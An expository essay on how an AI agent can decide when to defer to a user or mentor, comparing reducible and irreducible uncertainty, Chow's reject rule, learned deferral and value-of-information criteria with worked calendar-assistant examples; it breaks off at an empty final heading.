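# What an AI agent should base its decision to defer on when uncertainty cannot be reliably split

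## When an agent hands over control, and what it could base the choice on

An AI agent working on someone's behalf will face decisions it should not make alone. Many agents can pass these decisions to their user, a specialist or a stronger model. A *deference rule* determines, case by case, whether the agent acts or hands over. The *mentor* is the person or trusted system that receives the case and can answer the agent's question or take over its decision. An agent that never hands over will make mistakes in the cases it handles worst. But mentors' time is valuable, so an agent is of little use if it always hands over. The rule therefore needs a signal that separates the cases the agent should hand over from those it should handle itself. One popular proposal is the agent's own uncertainty, specifically the part that further knowledge would remove.

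*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant, built on a language model, that has access to its user's calendar and email and must organise a busy week. It may move a routine appointment by itself, but perhaps not cancel an important meeting. It becomes useless if it asks for confirmation too often, but if it asks too rarely, it will eventually act against the user's wishes.

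Suppose a client emails to ask whether Thursday's meeting can move to Friday. The assistant can accept, decline or pass the email to the user, who is the mentor here. For illustration, assume a loss of 20 units for accepting if the user needed the Thursday slot, 2 for declining if the move would have been harmless, and 1.5 for interrupting the user.

### Abstaining, asking and yielding control

"Handing over" covers at least three different acts. An agent *abstains* when it declines to decide and incurs a fixed penalty, with no model of who decides instead. The assistant would flag the client's email and leave it unanswered. Machine learning researchers have studied this for decades as classification with a reject option. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes learning to defer as a generalisation of abstention, in which the system routes the rejected case to an outside expert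 and its designers train the predictor and the deferral rule together.

An agent that asks the user a question still makes the decision itself. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to "book a flight to London", which omits the budget, the preferred departure time and the tolerance for layovers. At each turn, the agent in the paper either asks the user a question or commits to an action.

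An agent yields control when the mentor also takes over the acting. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) formalises this with a novice and an expert who share one body, such as a robot or a video-game character. At every time step, a coordination policy picks whose action the body carries out, so the novice can also take control back. The score is the reward from the environment minus a penalty for the expert's help. The penalty is a chosen fraction of the average reward per action, and at a fraction of one, a novice that delegates the whole task scores roughly zero. Older work on adjustable autonomy also limits how long the agent waits for a human. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011), the strategy H(5)A means that the agent gives the decision to the human, waits up to five units of time, and decides for itself if no answer has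 come.

The term "abstention" is used loosely. The grading instructions in *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether language-model agents hold back when they should, count refusals, clarifying questions and issues flagged for the user to decide as abstention.

For a deference rule the distinction has consequences. If abstaining has a fixed price, the agent need only estimate how badly it would do itself. Once a particular mentor answers or takes over, the mentor's performance enters the sum. Shaikh has the agent hand over when the expected cost of carrying on exceeds the expected cost of deferring. At the last step before an answer is due, this comes down to

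b < q − γ/L

where b is the agent's probability of being right, q the mentor's, γ the price of the hand-over and L the cost of a wrong answer. The agent may be able to estimate b from its own workings. To know q it has to know something about the mentor, and mentors vary: Mirsky and colleagues note that escalation does little good when the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide.

### Irreducible and reducible uncertainty

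Most research on deferral has focused on the agent's side, and particularly on the distinction between two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates it with a coin toss and an unfamiliar word. Watching earlier tosses of a fair coin doesn't help anyone predict whether the next will land heads or tails. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up. Uncertainty about the toss is *irreducible*, or aleatoric, because it would remain however much data of the same kind the agent had. Uncertainty about the word is *reducible*, or epistemic, because more data or knowledge would remove it. *Total predictive uncertainty* is the agent's uncertainty about the outcome from all causes together.

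Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that an agent that has to answer immediately may have no use for the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. The distinction matters when the agent can refuse, delay or look for more information, and handing over control gives it those options. This explains the appeal of the proposal to defer when reducible uncertainty is high, since those are the cases where someone else might know better.

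To apply it, the agent needs an *uncertainty decomposition*, a method that splits the total into the two parts. The standard one uses Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. An even bet between two outcomes has an entropy of one bit and a certainty has none. The agent consults several models that all fit its data, often an *ensemble* of neural networks trained from different random starting points. With N models whose predictions are p₁ to p_N and whose average prediction is p̄,

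H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ) = mutual information

The first term is total uncertainty. The second, the average entropy of the individual models, represents the irreducible part. Their difference represents the reducible part. It is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, or how much one would learn about the outcome from being told which model is right. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls this split standard for choosing new training data, selective prediction and spotting unfamiliar inputs.

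Suppose the assistant uses two models to predict whether the user needs the Thursday slot. Their average prediction is 50% in each row below, so the total uncertainty is one bit.

| The two models' probabilities | Total (bits) | Average entropy, "irreducible" | Mutual information, "reducible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

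Under the proposed rule, the assistant would handle the first row itself and pass the third to the user, even though its forecast is the same in both.

### Why the split is unreliable

The arithmetic is correct, but what the two terms stand for is unclear. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have used the two words for several distinct quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the entropy that the model's predictions would still have after infinite data, and the average entropy in the formula above. These can coincide in special cases but generally differ. "Epistemic" is similarly ambiguous. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review of the competing definitions, considers a learner like the one in the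 table's last row, left with two candidate models that contradict each other. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between models, but close to its minimum if the term means the number of models still in play, because the learner has already ruled out all but two.

Even with one definition fixed, the split depends on choices that have little to do with the case at hand. One is the description of the problem. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes that overlap when the learner sees one feature and separate cleanly when it sees a second, so that noise in the first setting becomes something learnable in the second. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about model classes: a richer model can resolve into structure what a simpler one treats as noise. (With agents that can ask follow-up questions, the boundary may even move in mid-conversation.)

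The loss function, which sets how heavily each error counts, also matters. Entropy corresponds to one particular loss. Under squared error the corresponding quantity is variance, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) gives the matching split, in which the reducible part is the variance of the models' probabilities. The two versions can rank cases differently by reducible uncertainty. Suppose two models give probabilities of 0% and 20% for one email, and 35% and 65% for another. Mutual information is higher for the first email (0.11 bits against 0.07), but variance is higher for the second (0.0225 against 0.01). An assistant with time to ask about only one email would pick a different one under each measure. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, see no contradiction in such results, because they derive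 each uncertainty measure from the chosen loss.

Calling uncertainty "reducible" also doesn't specify which data would reduce it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, can contradict the usual definition, which is that more data would reduce it. The proof's construction carries over easily to the assistant. Suppose the assistant has only seen internal meetings, where the user's choices look like coin flips. The user has a firm preference for client meetings, but the internal meetings carry no information about it. Mutual information for the client's email then stays at one bit after ten internal meetings or ten million, so the measure classes all of the uncertainty as reducible even though more internal meetings remove none of it. A single client meeting would resolve it, and presumably so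 would a single question to the user. Leaving the data unspecified is therefore an awkward gap in a theory of when to ask.

The formula's estimate can also be wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it on a fair coin with exact Bayesian updating, a very favourable setting, and found that it could still be far from the true long-run reduction when data were few. If the agent starts with every bias of the coin equally likely and the first toss comes up heads, it then gives heads a probability of two thirds, for a total entropy of 0.92 bits. The average entropy over the possible biases is 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.20 bits as "reducible". But the coin is fair, so more tosses will push the agent's forecast back towards 50% and its entropy up to one bit, making the true reduction −0.08 bits.

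*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a small ensemble's average prediction is confident, the reducible part of its uncertainty must look small, however much the agent doesn't know. Suppose two models put the chance of trouble at 5% on average. They differ most if one gives 0% and the other 10%, and the paper's formula then counts only 0.05 of the total 0.29 bits as reducible. With twenty models, one could be certain of trouble and nineteen certain of none, which gives the same average but makes all 0.29 bits count as reducible. Disagreement among trained networks also need not track the agent's ignorance. Young proves that in one training regime it shrinks to zero while the true reducible part stays positive, and that in another it merely reflects the networks' random starting values. Experiments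 on image classifiers have found that the estimated reducible and irreducible parts are strongly correlated.

Mutual information can still be useful. Bickford Smith and colleagues report that it beats total entropy as a guide to which example to label next, probably because it tracks what the model's parameters will learn in the short run, but deciding when to defer is a different task. Some researchers also defend the distinction between kinds of uncertainty, and Alamri and colleagues cite recent work that attributes the problems to the current mathematics instead.

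### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from the decision. An agent has beliefs p about an unknown z, a set of actions a, and a loss ℓ(a, z) for each combination. Its uncertainty is the loss it expects from the action that looks best:

h(p) = minₐ E_p[ℓ(a, z)]

This is an old result from decision theory, and it includes the familiar measures of uncertainty as special cases. If the action is a single guess and the loss is squared error, h is the variance. If the action is a full set of probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, h is the entropy.

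Let p be the assistant's probability that the user needs the Thursday slot. Accepting the client's request has an expected loss of 20p, and declining has an expected loss of 2(1 − p). At p = 50%, the assistant should decline, with an expected loss of 1 unit. At 5%, it should accept, and the expected loss is again 1 unit, although the entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.29. The expected loss of the better action peaks at 1.8 units when p is about 9%, so by this measure the assistant is most uncertain when it is 91% sure that the user doesn't need the slot.

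The same approach splits uncertainty into a reducible and an irreducible part. The reducible part is the drop in h the agent can expect from unlimited further data, and defining it requires stating the loss, the learning method and how the data will arrive. It is then well defined but can hardly be measured, since nobody has unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to put less weight on the decomposition and to estimate how much a finite amount of new data would reduce h.

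They also stress that h comes from the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. If the assistant puts p at 2%, it accepts and expects to lose 0.4 units. If p is actually 30%, accepting loses 6 units on average, while declining loses 1.4. The difference of 4.6 units is the assistant's *excess loss*, its expected loss minus that of a decision-maker who knows the true probabilities. The assistant could not detect this excess loss from its own calculation.

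### Five signals and two questions

If the agent cannot reliably split its uncertainty, the simplest option is to base the hand-over on total predictive uncertainty. The agent hands over control when the entropy of its forecast rises above a threshold, or when its confidence in the best answer falls below a threshold, regardless of where the uncertainty comes from.

Expected loss weights the probability of each possible mistake by how bad that mistake would be. The agent hands over control when even its best action has a higher expected loss than interrupting the user. With the losses given above, the assistant would consult the user when p is between 7.5% and 25%, and otherwise decide alone.

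Conformal risk control can set the threshold for whatever score the agent uses. The designer uses held-out cases with known outcomes to pick a threshold that keeps the average loss below a chosen level. The designer can judge any such threshold by its *coverage*, the share of cases the agent decides itself, and its *selective risk*, the agent's average loss on those cases.

Learned deferral uses past cases, including the mentor's decisions and their outcomes, to train a policy that predicts where the mentor will do better than the agent.

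The last candidate is the value of information, which is how much the agent can expect the mentor's answer to improve its decision, not counting the burden of asking. The agent considers the answers it might get, works out what it would do after each, and checks whether the average improvement outweighs that burden. Dong and colleagues contrast this with confidence thresholds, which someone has to retune for each task and which don't account for the stakes.

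These signals conflict most in two situations. In the first, the assistant has never dealt with this client, so its uncertainty is largely reducible, but the user took over the account yesterday and hasn't dealt with the client either. Does reducible uncertainty matter only when the mentor knows more? In the second, the assistant knows from a long and accurate record that 9% of such moves go badly, but nobody can tell in advance which ones. The best action loses 1.8 units on average whoever takes it, and that average loss might be 1,800 with a larger contract. When the stakes are that high, is irreducible risk a reason to hand over the decision?

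## Which uncertainty matters depends on what the mentor knows

Both questions turn on how well the user would handle the same email. In each case the agent has two options. If it acts, it can expect to lose T, the expected loss of its best action, which is its total predictive uncertainty under the chosen loss. If it hands over, it can expect to lose M, the mentor's expected loss on the same case, plus c, the cost of asking. It should therefore defer when

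T > M + c

Each case adds its own loss to the total, so choosing the option with the lower loss in each case also gives the lowest average loss. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove this for a cascade, in which a small classifier either answers or passes the input to one that takes more compute. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the first classifier should pass the input on when the second's probability of being right is higher by more than c. Shaikh's inequality is the same rule with a loss of L for each mistake. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for any loss.

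If the mentor only has time for a fixed share of the cases, the agent should hand over those where T − M is largest. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this amounts to setting c just high enough to keep the hand-overs within the limit.

The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is useful only because it can help predict M, since neither appears in the rule itself. Let I, the irreducible part of T, be the loss that a decider who knew the true probabilities would still expect. Let R, the reducible part, be the agent's loss in excess of I, so that T = I + R. The agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so it has to average I and R over the possibilities it considers open.

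### Four mentors

An agent that abstains incurs a fixed loss ε, so M + c equals ε and the agent should abstain whenever T > ε. This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems. If every mistake has a loss of 1, T is one minus the probability of the most likely answer, so the agent abstains when that probability is below 1 − ε. Chow's original version assumes the true probabilities are available, so all of T is irreducible. For an agent that has learned from limited data, T also includes reducible uncertainty, and the rule gives both parts equal weight.

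The same threshold works for a real mentor who is equally reliable in every case, because M is then a constant. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the mentor doesn't have to be equally reliable. The agent's own confidence is a good enough guide as long as the mentor's advantage is largest in the cases where the agent is least confident. Lin and colleagues doubt that this holds for agents working through long tasks, because two runs can be equally likely to fail even when a brief question would save only one of them and the other can't be saved at all.

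Now suppose the mentor knows the true probabilities but not the outcome. For instance, an experienced account manager might know exactly how often moving a client's meeting causes trouble without knowing whether this move will. The mentor's expected loss is then I, so the agent should defer when T − I > c. Since T − I is the excess loss R, the decision depends only on whether R > c.

Franc and Paplham (2025) derive the same threshold differently in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*. In their set-up, a predictor that answers incurs its excess loss, which is its own loss minus that of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. A predictor that rejects the case incurs a fixed penalty δ. They prove that the best policy is to reject when the expected excess loss is greater than δ, and they call this the *epistemic reject option*. Their paper has no mentor, so reading δ as the penalty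 for asking one is an interpretation, but the algebra supports it. Adding the ideal predictor's loss to both options leaves the choice unchanged. Answering then incurs the agent's full loss, and rejecting incurs the ideal predictor's loss plus δ, which is the total loss from asking a mentor who is as good as the ideal predictor.

For an agent that updates its beliefs exactly, excess loss equals mutual information under logarithmic loss and the variance of the models' predictions under squared error. The popular proposal to defer on reducible uncertainty is therefore exactly right for this one mentor if the agent's beliefs are sound and its measure of uncertainty matches its loss.

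Franc and Paplham's running example shows how far deferring on epistemic uncertainty departs from Chow's rule. The task is to predict a number y from a number x under squared error, where y has a noise variance of 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)². At x = 0, the centre of the inputs, the variance is 2.66. With a rejection cost of 2, an agent that follows Chow's rule will reject that input however much data it collects. With an epistemic rejection cost of 1, the agent will answer once its estimate of the average y is good enough. Its answers will still miss by a lot, but nobody with the same inputs could do much better.

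A third kind of mentor shares the agent's beliefs. The user who took over the account yesterday may have the same doubts as the assistant, for the same reasons. M then equals T, and T > T + c is never true when c, the penalty for asking, is positive. The same is true of an agent that escalates to an identical copy of itself with the same inputs.

The fourth mentor has side information. Physicians diagnosing acute gastrointestinal bleeding may consider whether the patient takes anticoagulants, which the standard nine-variable risk score leaves out. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) uses this as its example of knowledge that no algorithm trained on those nine variables can capture. Such an algorithm cannot explain why two patients with identical scores have different outcomes, and training it on more patients described by the same variables wouldn't help. M can therefore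 be lower than I, and the agent may have good reason to defer even when its reducible uncertainty is zero.

This can even reverse the popular proposal. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Matsnev that asks the user when uncertainty comes mainly from ambiguity rather than the agent's ignorance. Users can explain what they meant, but they may not know the facts the agent is missing.

Side information doesn't guarantee that the mentor will decide better, but it can make the mentor worth asking. Pugnana and colleagues construct a task in which two yes-or-no features together determine which of four labels is correct. The classifier sees only the first feature and the expert only the second, so accuracy is 50% whoever decides, and the classifier has no reason to hand over. If the expert instead tells the classifier the second feature, the classifier can get every case right.

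One expression covers all these mentors. Suppose the mentor would remove a share s of the irreducible loss and a share k of the reducible loss. The gain from handing over, T − M, is then sI + kR, and the agent should defer when

sI + kR > c

A mentor who knows the true probabilities has s = 0 and k = 1. A like-minded mentor has s = k = 0. Side information makes s positive. A mentor who is always right has s = k = 1, which gives Chow's rule with ε equal to c. In practice, s and k will vary from case to case.

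### Two cases with the same total uncertainty

Suppose the agent loses one unit for every mistake and 0.1 units each time it asks. In case A, it has to predict the toss of a coin that it knows to be fair. In case B, it has two models that it considers equally likely to be right, and each is certain of a different outcome. In both cases, the agent's best guess has an even chance of being wrong, so T is 0.5. In case A, all of this uncertainty is irreducible, since someone who knew the true probabilities would also be wrong half the time. In case B, all of it is reducible, because someone who knew the true probabilities would know which model was right and never make a mistake.

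The table lists the total penalty for handing over, which is 0.3 in the first row. The agent should hand over when this penalty is below 0.5.

| Who receives the case | Cost in case A | Cost in case B | Cases to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fixed rejection cost) | 0.3 | 0.3 | A and B |
| A mentor who knows the true probabilities | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | B |
| A mentor who shares the agent's beliefs | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | Neither |
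| A mentor who is right 90% of the time in A and knows nothing extra in B | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | A |

The agent's beliefs are the same in every row, yet all four possible decisions occur, so even a perfectly accurate measure of the agent's own uncertainty could not produce them all. The agent also needs to know that, with this penalty for deferring, a mentor has to be right more than 60% of the time to be worth using.

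Using the wrong signal can be worse than having no mentor. Suppose the two cases are equally common and the mentor is the one in the last row. The best policy hands over A and keeps B, for an average loss of 0.35. An agent that defers on reducible uncertainty does the opposite, and its average loss is 0.55, compared with 0.5 if it never asked. Total uncertainty doesn't distinguish the cases, so an agent that relies on it will hand over both, for an average loss of 0.4, or neither.

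Jitkrittum and colleagues identify similar failures in cascades that rely on the first classifier's confidence. If some training labels are random, both classifiers perform at chance on those inputs. The first has low confidence and passes them on, and the second uses more compute without doing better. This is case A with a mentor who knows only the probabilities. If the second classifier is a specialist, the first may also pass on inputs outside the speciality, where the second does worse than the first.

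One remedy is to build the mentor's strengths into the measure of uncertainty. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) reweights the probabilities of the possible labels according to the expert's loss on each, and applies a threshold like Chow's to the result. The agent then defers only when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert.

### Limits on both risk and excess loss

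A designer who doesn't know how much loss to assign to abstaining may prefer to set limits on the agent's performance. These could include a limit on its selective risk and another on its average excess loss on the cases it decides. The second would stop the agent from deciding many cases that a better-informed decider would have handled much better. Within these limits, the designer wants the agent to decide as many cases as possible.

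Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove what the best policy looks like. The agent should score each case by

(1 − λ)I + λR, with λ between 1/2 and 1

and decide the cases whose score is below a threshold. The two limits determine λ and the threshold. The same family of scores is best if the designer fixes the coverage and one of the limits, and minimises the other quantity.

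The proof attaches a price to each limit. Let a be the price of using up the risk limit and b the price of using up the limit on excess loss. Deciding one more case adds one unit of coverage. It also adds I + R to the risk and R to the excess loss, so it is worthwhile when

aI + (a + b)R < 1

Reducible loss counts against both limits, so reducible uncertainty gets a weight of a + b, while irreducible loss counts only against the limit on risk, so irreducible uncertainty gets a weight of a. Since b cannot be negative, the weight on irreducible uncertainty is never the larger of the two. Dividing both sides by 2a + b makes the weights add up to one, and the weight on reducible uncertainty becomes λ = (a + b)/(2a + b).

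If only the risk limit restricts the agent, b is zero and λ is 1/2. The score is then half of total uncertainty, so it ranks cases in the same order as Chow's rule. If only the limit on excess loss restricts the agent, a is zero and λ is 1, which gives the epistemic reject option. If a and b are equal, λ is 2/3 and reducible uncertainty counts twice as much as irreducible uncertainty.

The theorem requires average losses to be finite and scores to be continuously distributed across cases. When every mistake has a loss of one, many cases can have the same score, and the best policy may have to accept a random fraction of those at the threshold. The theorem also uses the true values of I and R, based on the actual probabilities, and the agent can only estimate these values.

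In the example above, cases A and B both score 0.25 when λ is 1/2. At any higher λ, B scores more than A, for instance 0.33 against 0.17 when λ is 2/3. So no score in this family would lead the agent to defer on A but not on B, even though that is the right policy for the mentor with side information about A.

The two results are compatible because the theorem is about abstention. When the agent gives up a case, that case drops out of both averages, no matter who decides it afterwards or how well. The range of λ depends on what the designer chooses to limit, whereas the shares s and k depend on what the mentor knows. A designer who used the theorem's score to select cases for a mentor with side information could therefore send the wrong ones.

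### Does reducible uncertainty matter only when the mentor knows more?

This is nearly true when the mentor takes over the decision. If the mentor can't remove any of the agent's reducible loss, k is zero and the gain from handing over doesn't depend on R, however large R is. So the assistant's unfamiliarity with the client is no reason to interrupt a user who took over the account yesterday and is equally unfamiliar with them.

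The claim fails when the agent can abstain for a fixed penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.3 and the irreducible loss from deciding is 0.2. If there is no reducible loss, the agent should decide. If the reducible loss is also 0.2, the total loss from deciding is 0.4, so the agent should abstain, even though nobody who knows more is available. Many agents can abstain in this way, for example by not moving a meeting.

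A mentor's extra knowledge also has to change the decision to make consulting worthwhile. Paplhám and colleagues give an example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.55 to a picture being a cat, when the true probability is 0.9. The model's excess loss is 0.29 under the logarithmic loss, but zero if the task is only to name the animal, because both probabilities lead to the answer "cat". A mentor who knew the true probability would give the same answer.

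A mentor can also be better than the assistant because they have more options. The user may be just as unsure as the assistant about the Thursday slot but able to phone the client and suggest a third day. That option lowers M even though the two know the same things, and it can justify deferring whichever kind of uncertainty the assistant has.

Irreducible uncertainty can also be a reason to defer. The 9% of moves that go badly may look like chance in the assistant's records, even though the user knows why they wanted this particular Thursday.

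### When errors in the split change the decision

Suppose the agent gets T right but wrongly counts an amount d of irreducible loss as reducible. Its estimate of the gain from handing over then changes by (k − s)d. The error does no harm if the mentor would remove equal shares of both kinds of loss, as is the case under Chow's rule, with the mentor who is always right and with the like-minded mentor. It does most harm with a mentor who knows the true probabilities but not the outcome, because the agent then adds all of d to the estimated gain.

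The theorem of Paplhám and colleagues has the same property. Their score is (1 − λ)T + (2λ − 1)R, so an error of d in the split changes it by (2λ − 1)d, which is zero when λ is 1/2 and d when λ is 1. The split also makes little difference if total and reducible uncertainty rank the cases in nearly the same order, as they did on most of the paper's datasets.

Even where the split matters, an error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule. With a rejection cost of 0.2 and two possible answers, an agent that knows one answer is more than 80% likely can give it without knowing whether the probability is 88% or 96%. Similarly, if the mentor knows the true probabilities, an agent that estimates its reducible loss in case B at 0.15 instead of 0.5 will still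 defer, but it will wrongly keep the case if its estimate is 0.05.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the loss from a wrong decision is the difference between the two options. With the same mentor, wrongly keeping case B loses 0.4 and wrongly handing over case A loses only 0.1, so underestimating reducible uncertainty is the worse mistake here. Christensen and colleagues find that small ensembles underestimate reducible uncertainty when their average prediction is confident, which is therefore a particular problem for agents with this kind of mentor.

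Errors in T itself are harder to avoid. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) helps explain what goes wrong. Under the logarithmic loss, a model's actual expected loss is the entropy of the true probabilities plus the divergence between them and the model's probabilities. The best policy therefore rejects a case when the divergence is above a threshold, which is lower for cases with noisier outcomes. But the agent can't observe the divergence, so it will keep cases where it is confidently wrong, whatever threshold the designer has chosen.

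The remaining quantity is M. If the agent has a record of the mentor's past decisions, it can use it to estimate M without needing the split. But the estimate can go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to experts whose reliability changes, so that the agent compares its own chance of being right with the expert's current chance. If the mentor in the last row of the table became tired and slipped from 90% to 55% accuracy in case A, the agent should stop deferring in that case, even though its own uncertainty would be unchanged.

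## Rules based on the value of the mentor's answer

The rule T > M + c applies when a mentor takes over the decision. If the mentor only answers a question, the agent still makes the choice, so the relevant measure is the *value of information*, which is the utility the agent can expect after hearing the answer minus the utility it can expect now. This measure from decision theory goes back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966).

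Suppose the agent has beliefs b about an unknown θ and can ask a question q with possible answers y. Its beliefs after hearing y are b_y. In the form that Dong and colleagues use for language-model agents,

V(b) = maxₐ E_b[U(θ, a)]

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here p(y | q) is the probability of answer y to question q. The agent should ask q if VoI(q) is greater than c, the penalty for asking.

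For example, suppose the agent must choose between options A and B. It believes A is right with probability 0.7. A right choice is worth 10 units and a wrong one is worth nothing. If the agent chooses now, it will pick A, which has an expected value of 7 units.

| Mentor | Expected utility after the answer | Value of the answer | Gain from yielding control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 10 | 3 | 3 |
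| Right 80% of the time | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Right 65% of the time | 7 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Right 10% of the time | 9 | 2 | −6 |

The mentor who is right 80% of the time will recommend B in 38% of cases. When that happens, the agent's probability for B rises from 30% to 63%, so it switches to B. If the mentor who is right 65% of the time recommends B, the agent's probability for A only falls to 56%. The agent chooses A whatever this mentor recommends, so the answer has no value. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.5 units, the agent should ask any of these mentors except the one who is right 65% of the time.

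The agent is 70% sure of A in every row, so its uncertainty again can't show which mentors are worth asking. The expected fall in uncertainty isn't reliable either. The answer from the mentor who is right 65% of the time removes 0.06 bits of entropy on average but never changes the agent's choice. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this expected fall is a special case of the value of information, in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives to the truth. An agent that maximises the expected fall may ask informative questions that are irrelevant to the task.

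### Hearing advice and yielding control

Yielding control to the mentor who is right 80% of the time gains as much as hearing their advice, because the agent would follow the advice anyway. Listening to the mentor who is right 65% of the time loses nothing, but yielding to them loses half a unit. Advice from the mentor who is nearly always wrong is very useful, since the agent can do the opposite, but yielding to them would nearly always lead to the wrong decision.

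I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower an ideal agent's expected utility. The agent can choose the best action for each possible answer, and the action it would have taken without the answer is always among its options. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) explains that this result requires the answer to be free and to leave the agent's options and their utilities unchanged. The agent must also maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real agents will meet these conditions, partly because exact updating is computationally intractable. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may also refuse free information, because the information might mislead it.

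Yielding control breaks the condition about options. Once the mentor has the decision, the agent can no longer hear "B" and choose A.

Yielding can still be better than deciding alone. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of one's own, like giving the expert power of attorney. The blog post *local trust* applies this to a single subject. In its example, a weather forecaster always gives the probability of rain as 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%, and your own probability is 40%. If the forecast is 75%, you move to 70%, because you think the forecaster is slightly overconfident at that level. If it is 100%, you become certain of rain.

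Suppose someone offers a bet that wins 10 units if it rains and loses 26 if it doesn't. On your own, you would decline and gain nothing. The forecaster would accept whenever the forecast chance of rain was 75% or above, gaining an average of 1 unit in those cases. If you heard the forecast and then decided, you would accept only at 100%, gaining an average of 1.67 units over the same cases. Here, hearing the forecast and deciding yourself is better than letting the forecaster decide, and either is better than deciding without help.

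The agent may also know something the mentor doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that has written code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. If the assistant always leaves the decision to the user, the user should approve only on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code immediately and leaves only modern code to the user, the average is 1.75.

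If the assistant could tell the user which code it had written, the user could approve only the two good combinations, which would give an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without loss. An agent that hands over a case should therefore pass on what it knows.

### Answers that help with later decisions

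The formula assumes that the agent acts immediately after the mentor answers and that nothing else depends on the answer, but an answer can also improve later decisions.

Suppose the agent must choose between A and B ten times, gets no feedback on its choices, and loses 5 units each time it asks for a perfect answer. The answer is worth only 3 units for a single decision, so the agent won't ask, and it can expect 70 units over the ten decisions. If the user has a fixed preference that the agent doesn't know, one question would settle all ten decisions and bring the total to 95 units after subtracting the 5 units for asking.

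Now suppose the right option varies independently from one occasion to the next, and A is right 70% of the time. The agent then learns nothing about tomorrow from an answer about today. The answer is still worth 3 units, which is less than the agent loses by asking. The agent's total uncertainty and the one-step value of asking are the same as with the fixed preference. But uncertainty about a fixed preference is reducible, so an answer about one case carries over to the others. A deference rule can therefore use reducible uncertainty both to help predict how well the mentor would do on this case and to estimate how much the agent could learn for later ones. A mentor with side information can remove irreducible uncertainty too, but the agent would have to ask again each time.

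One-step calculations also overlook the value of answers that are useful only in combination. In the table, the answer from a mentor who is right 65% of the time is worth nothing. But if two such mentors make independent errors and both recommend B, the agent's probability for B rises to 60%, and the agent should switch to B. The two answers together are worth 0.41 units. An agent that values one answer at a time never gets this benefit because it never asks the first mentor.

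The full solution replaces V(b_y) with the value of the best plan from that point on, including any further questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that planning this exactly is intractable, so their assistant uses a "myopic" method that looks one step ahead. The method does account for possible user corrections after the assistant acts. If asking reduces the value by 1 unit and a correction reduces it by 2, choosing A and waiting for a correction has an expected value of 9.4 units, compared with 9 for asking first. Waiting only works if the user notices the mistake and can still undo it.

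### The confidently mistaken agent

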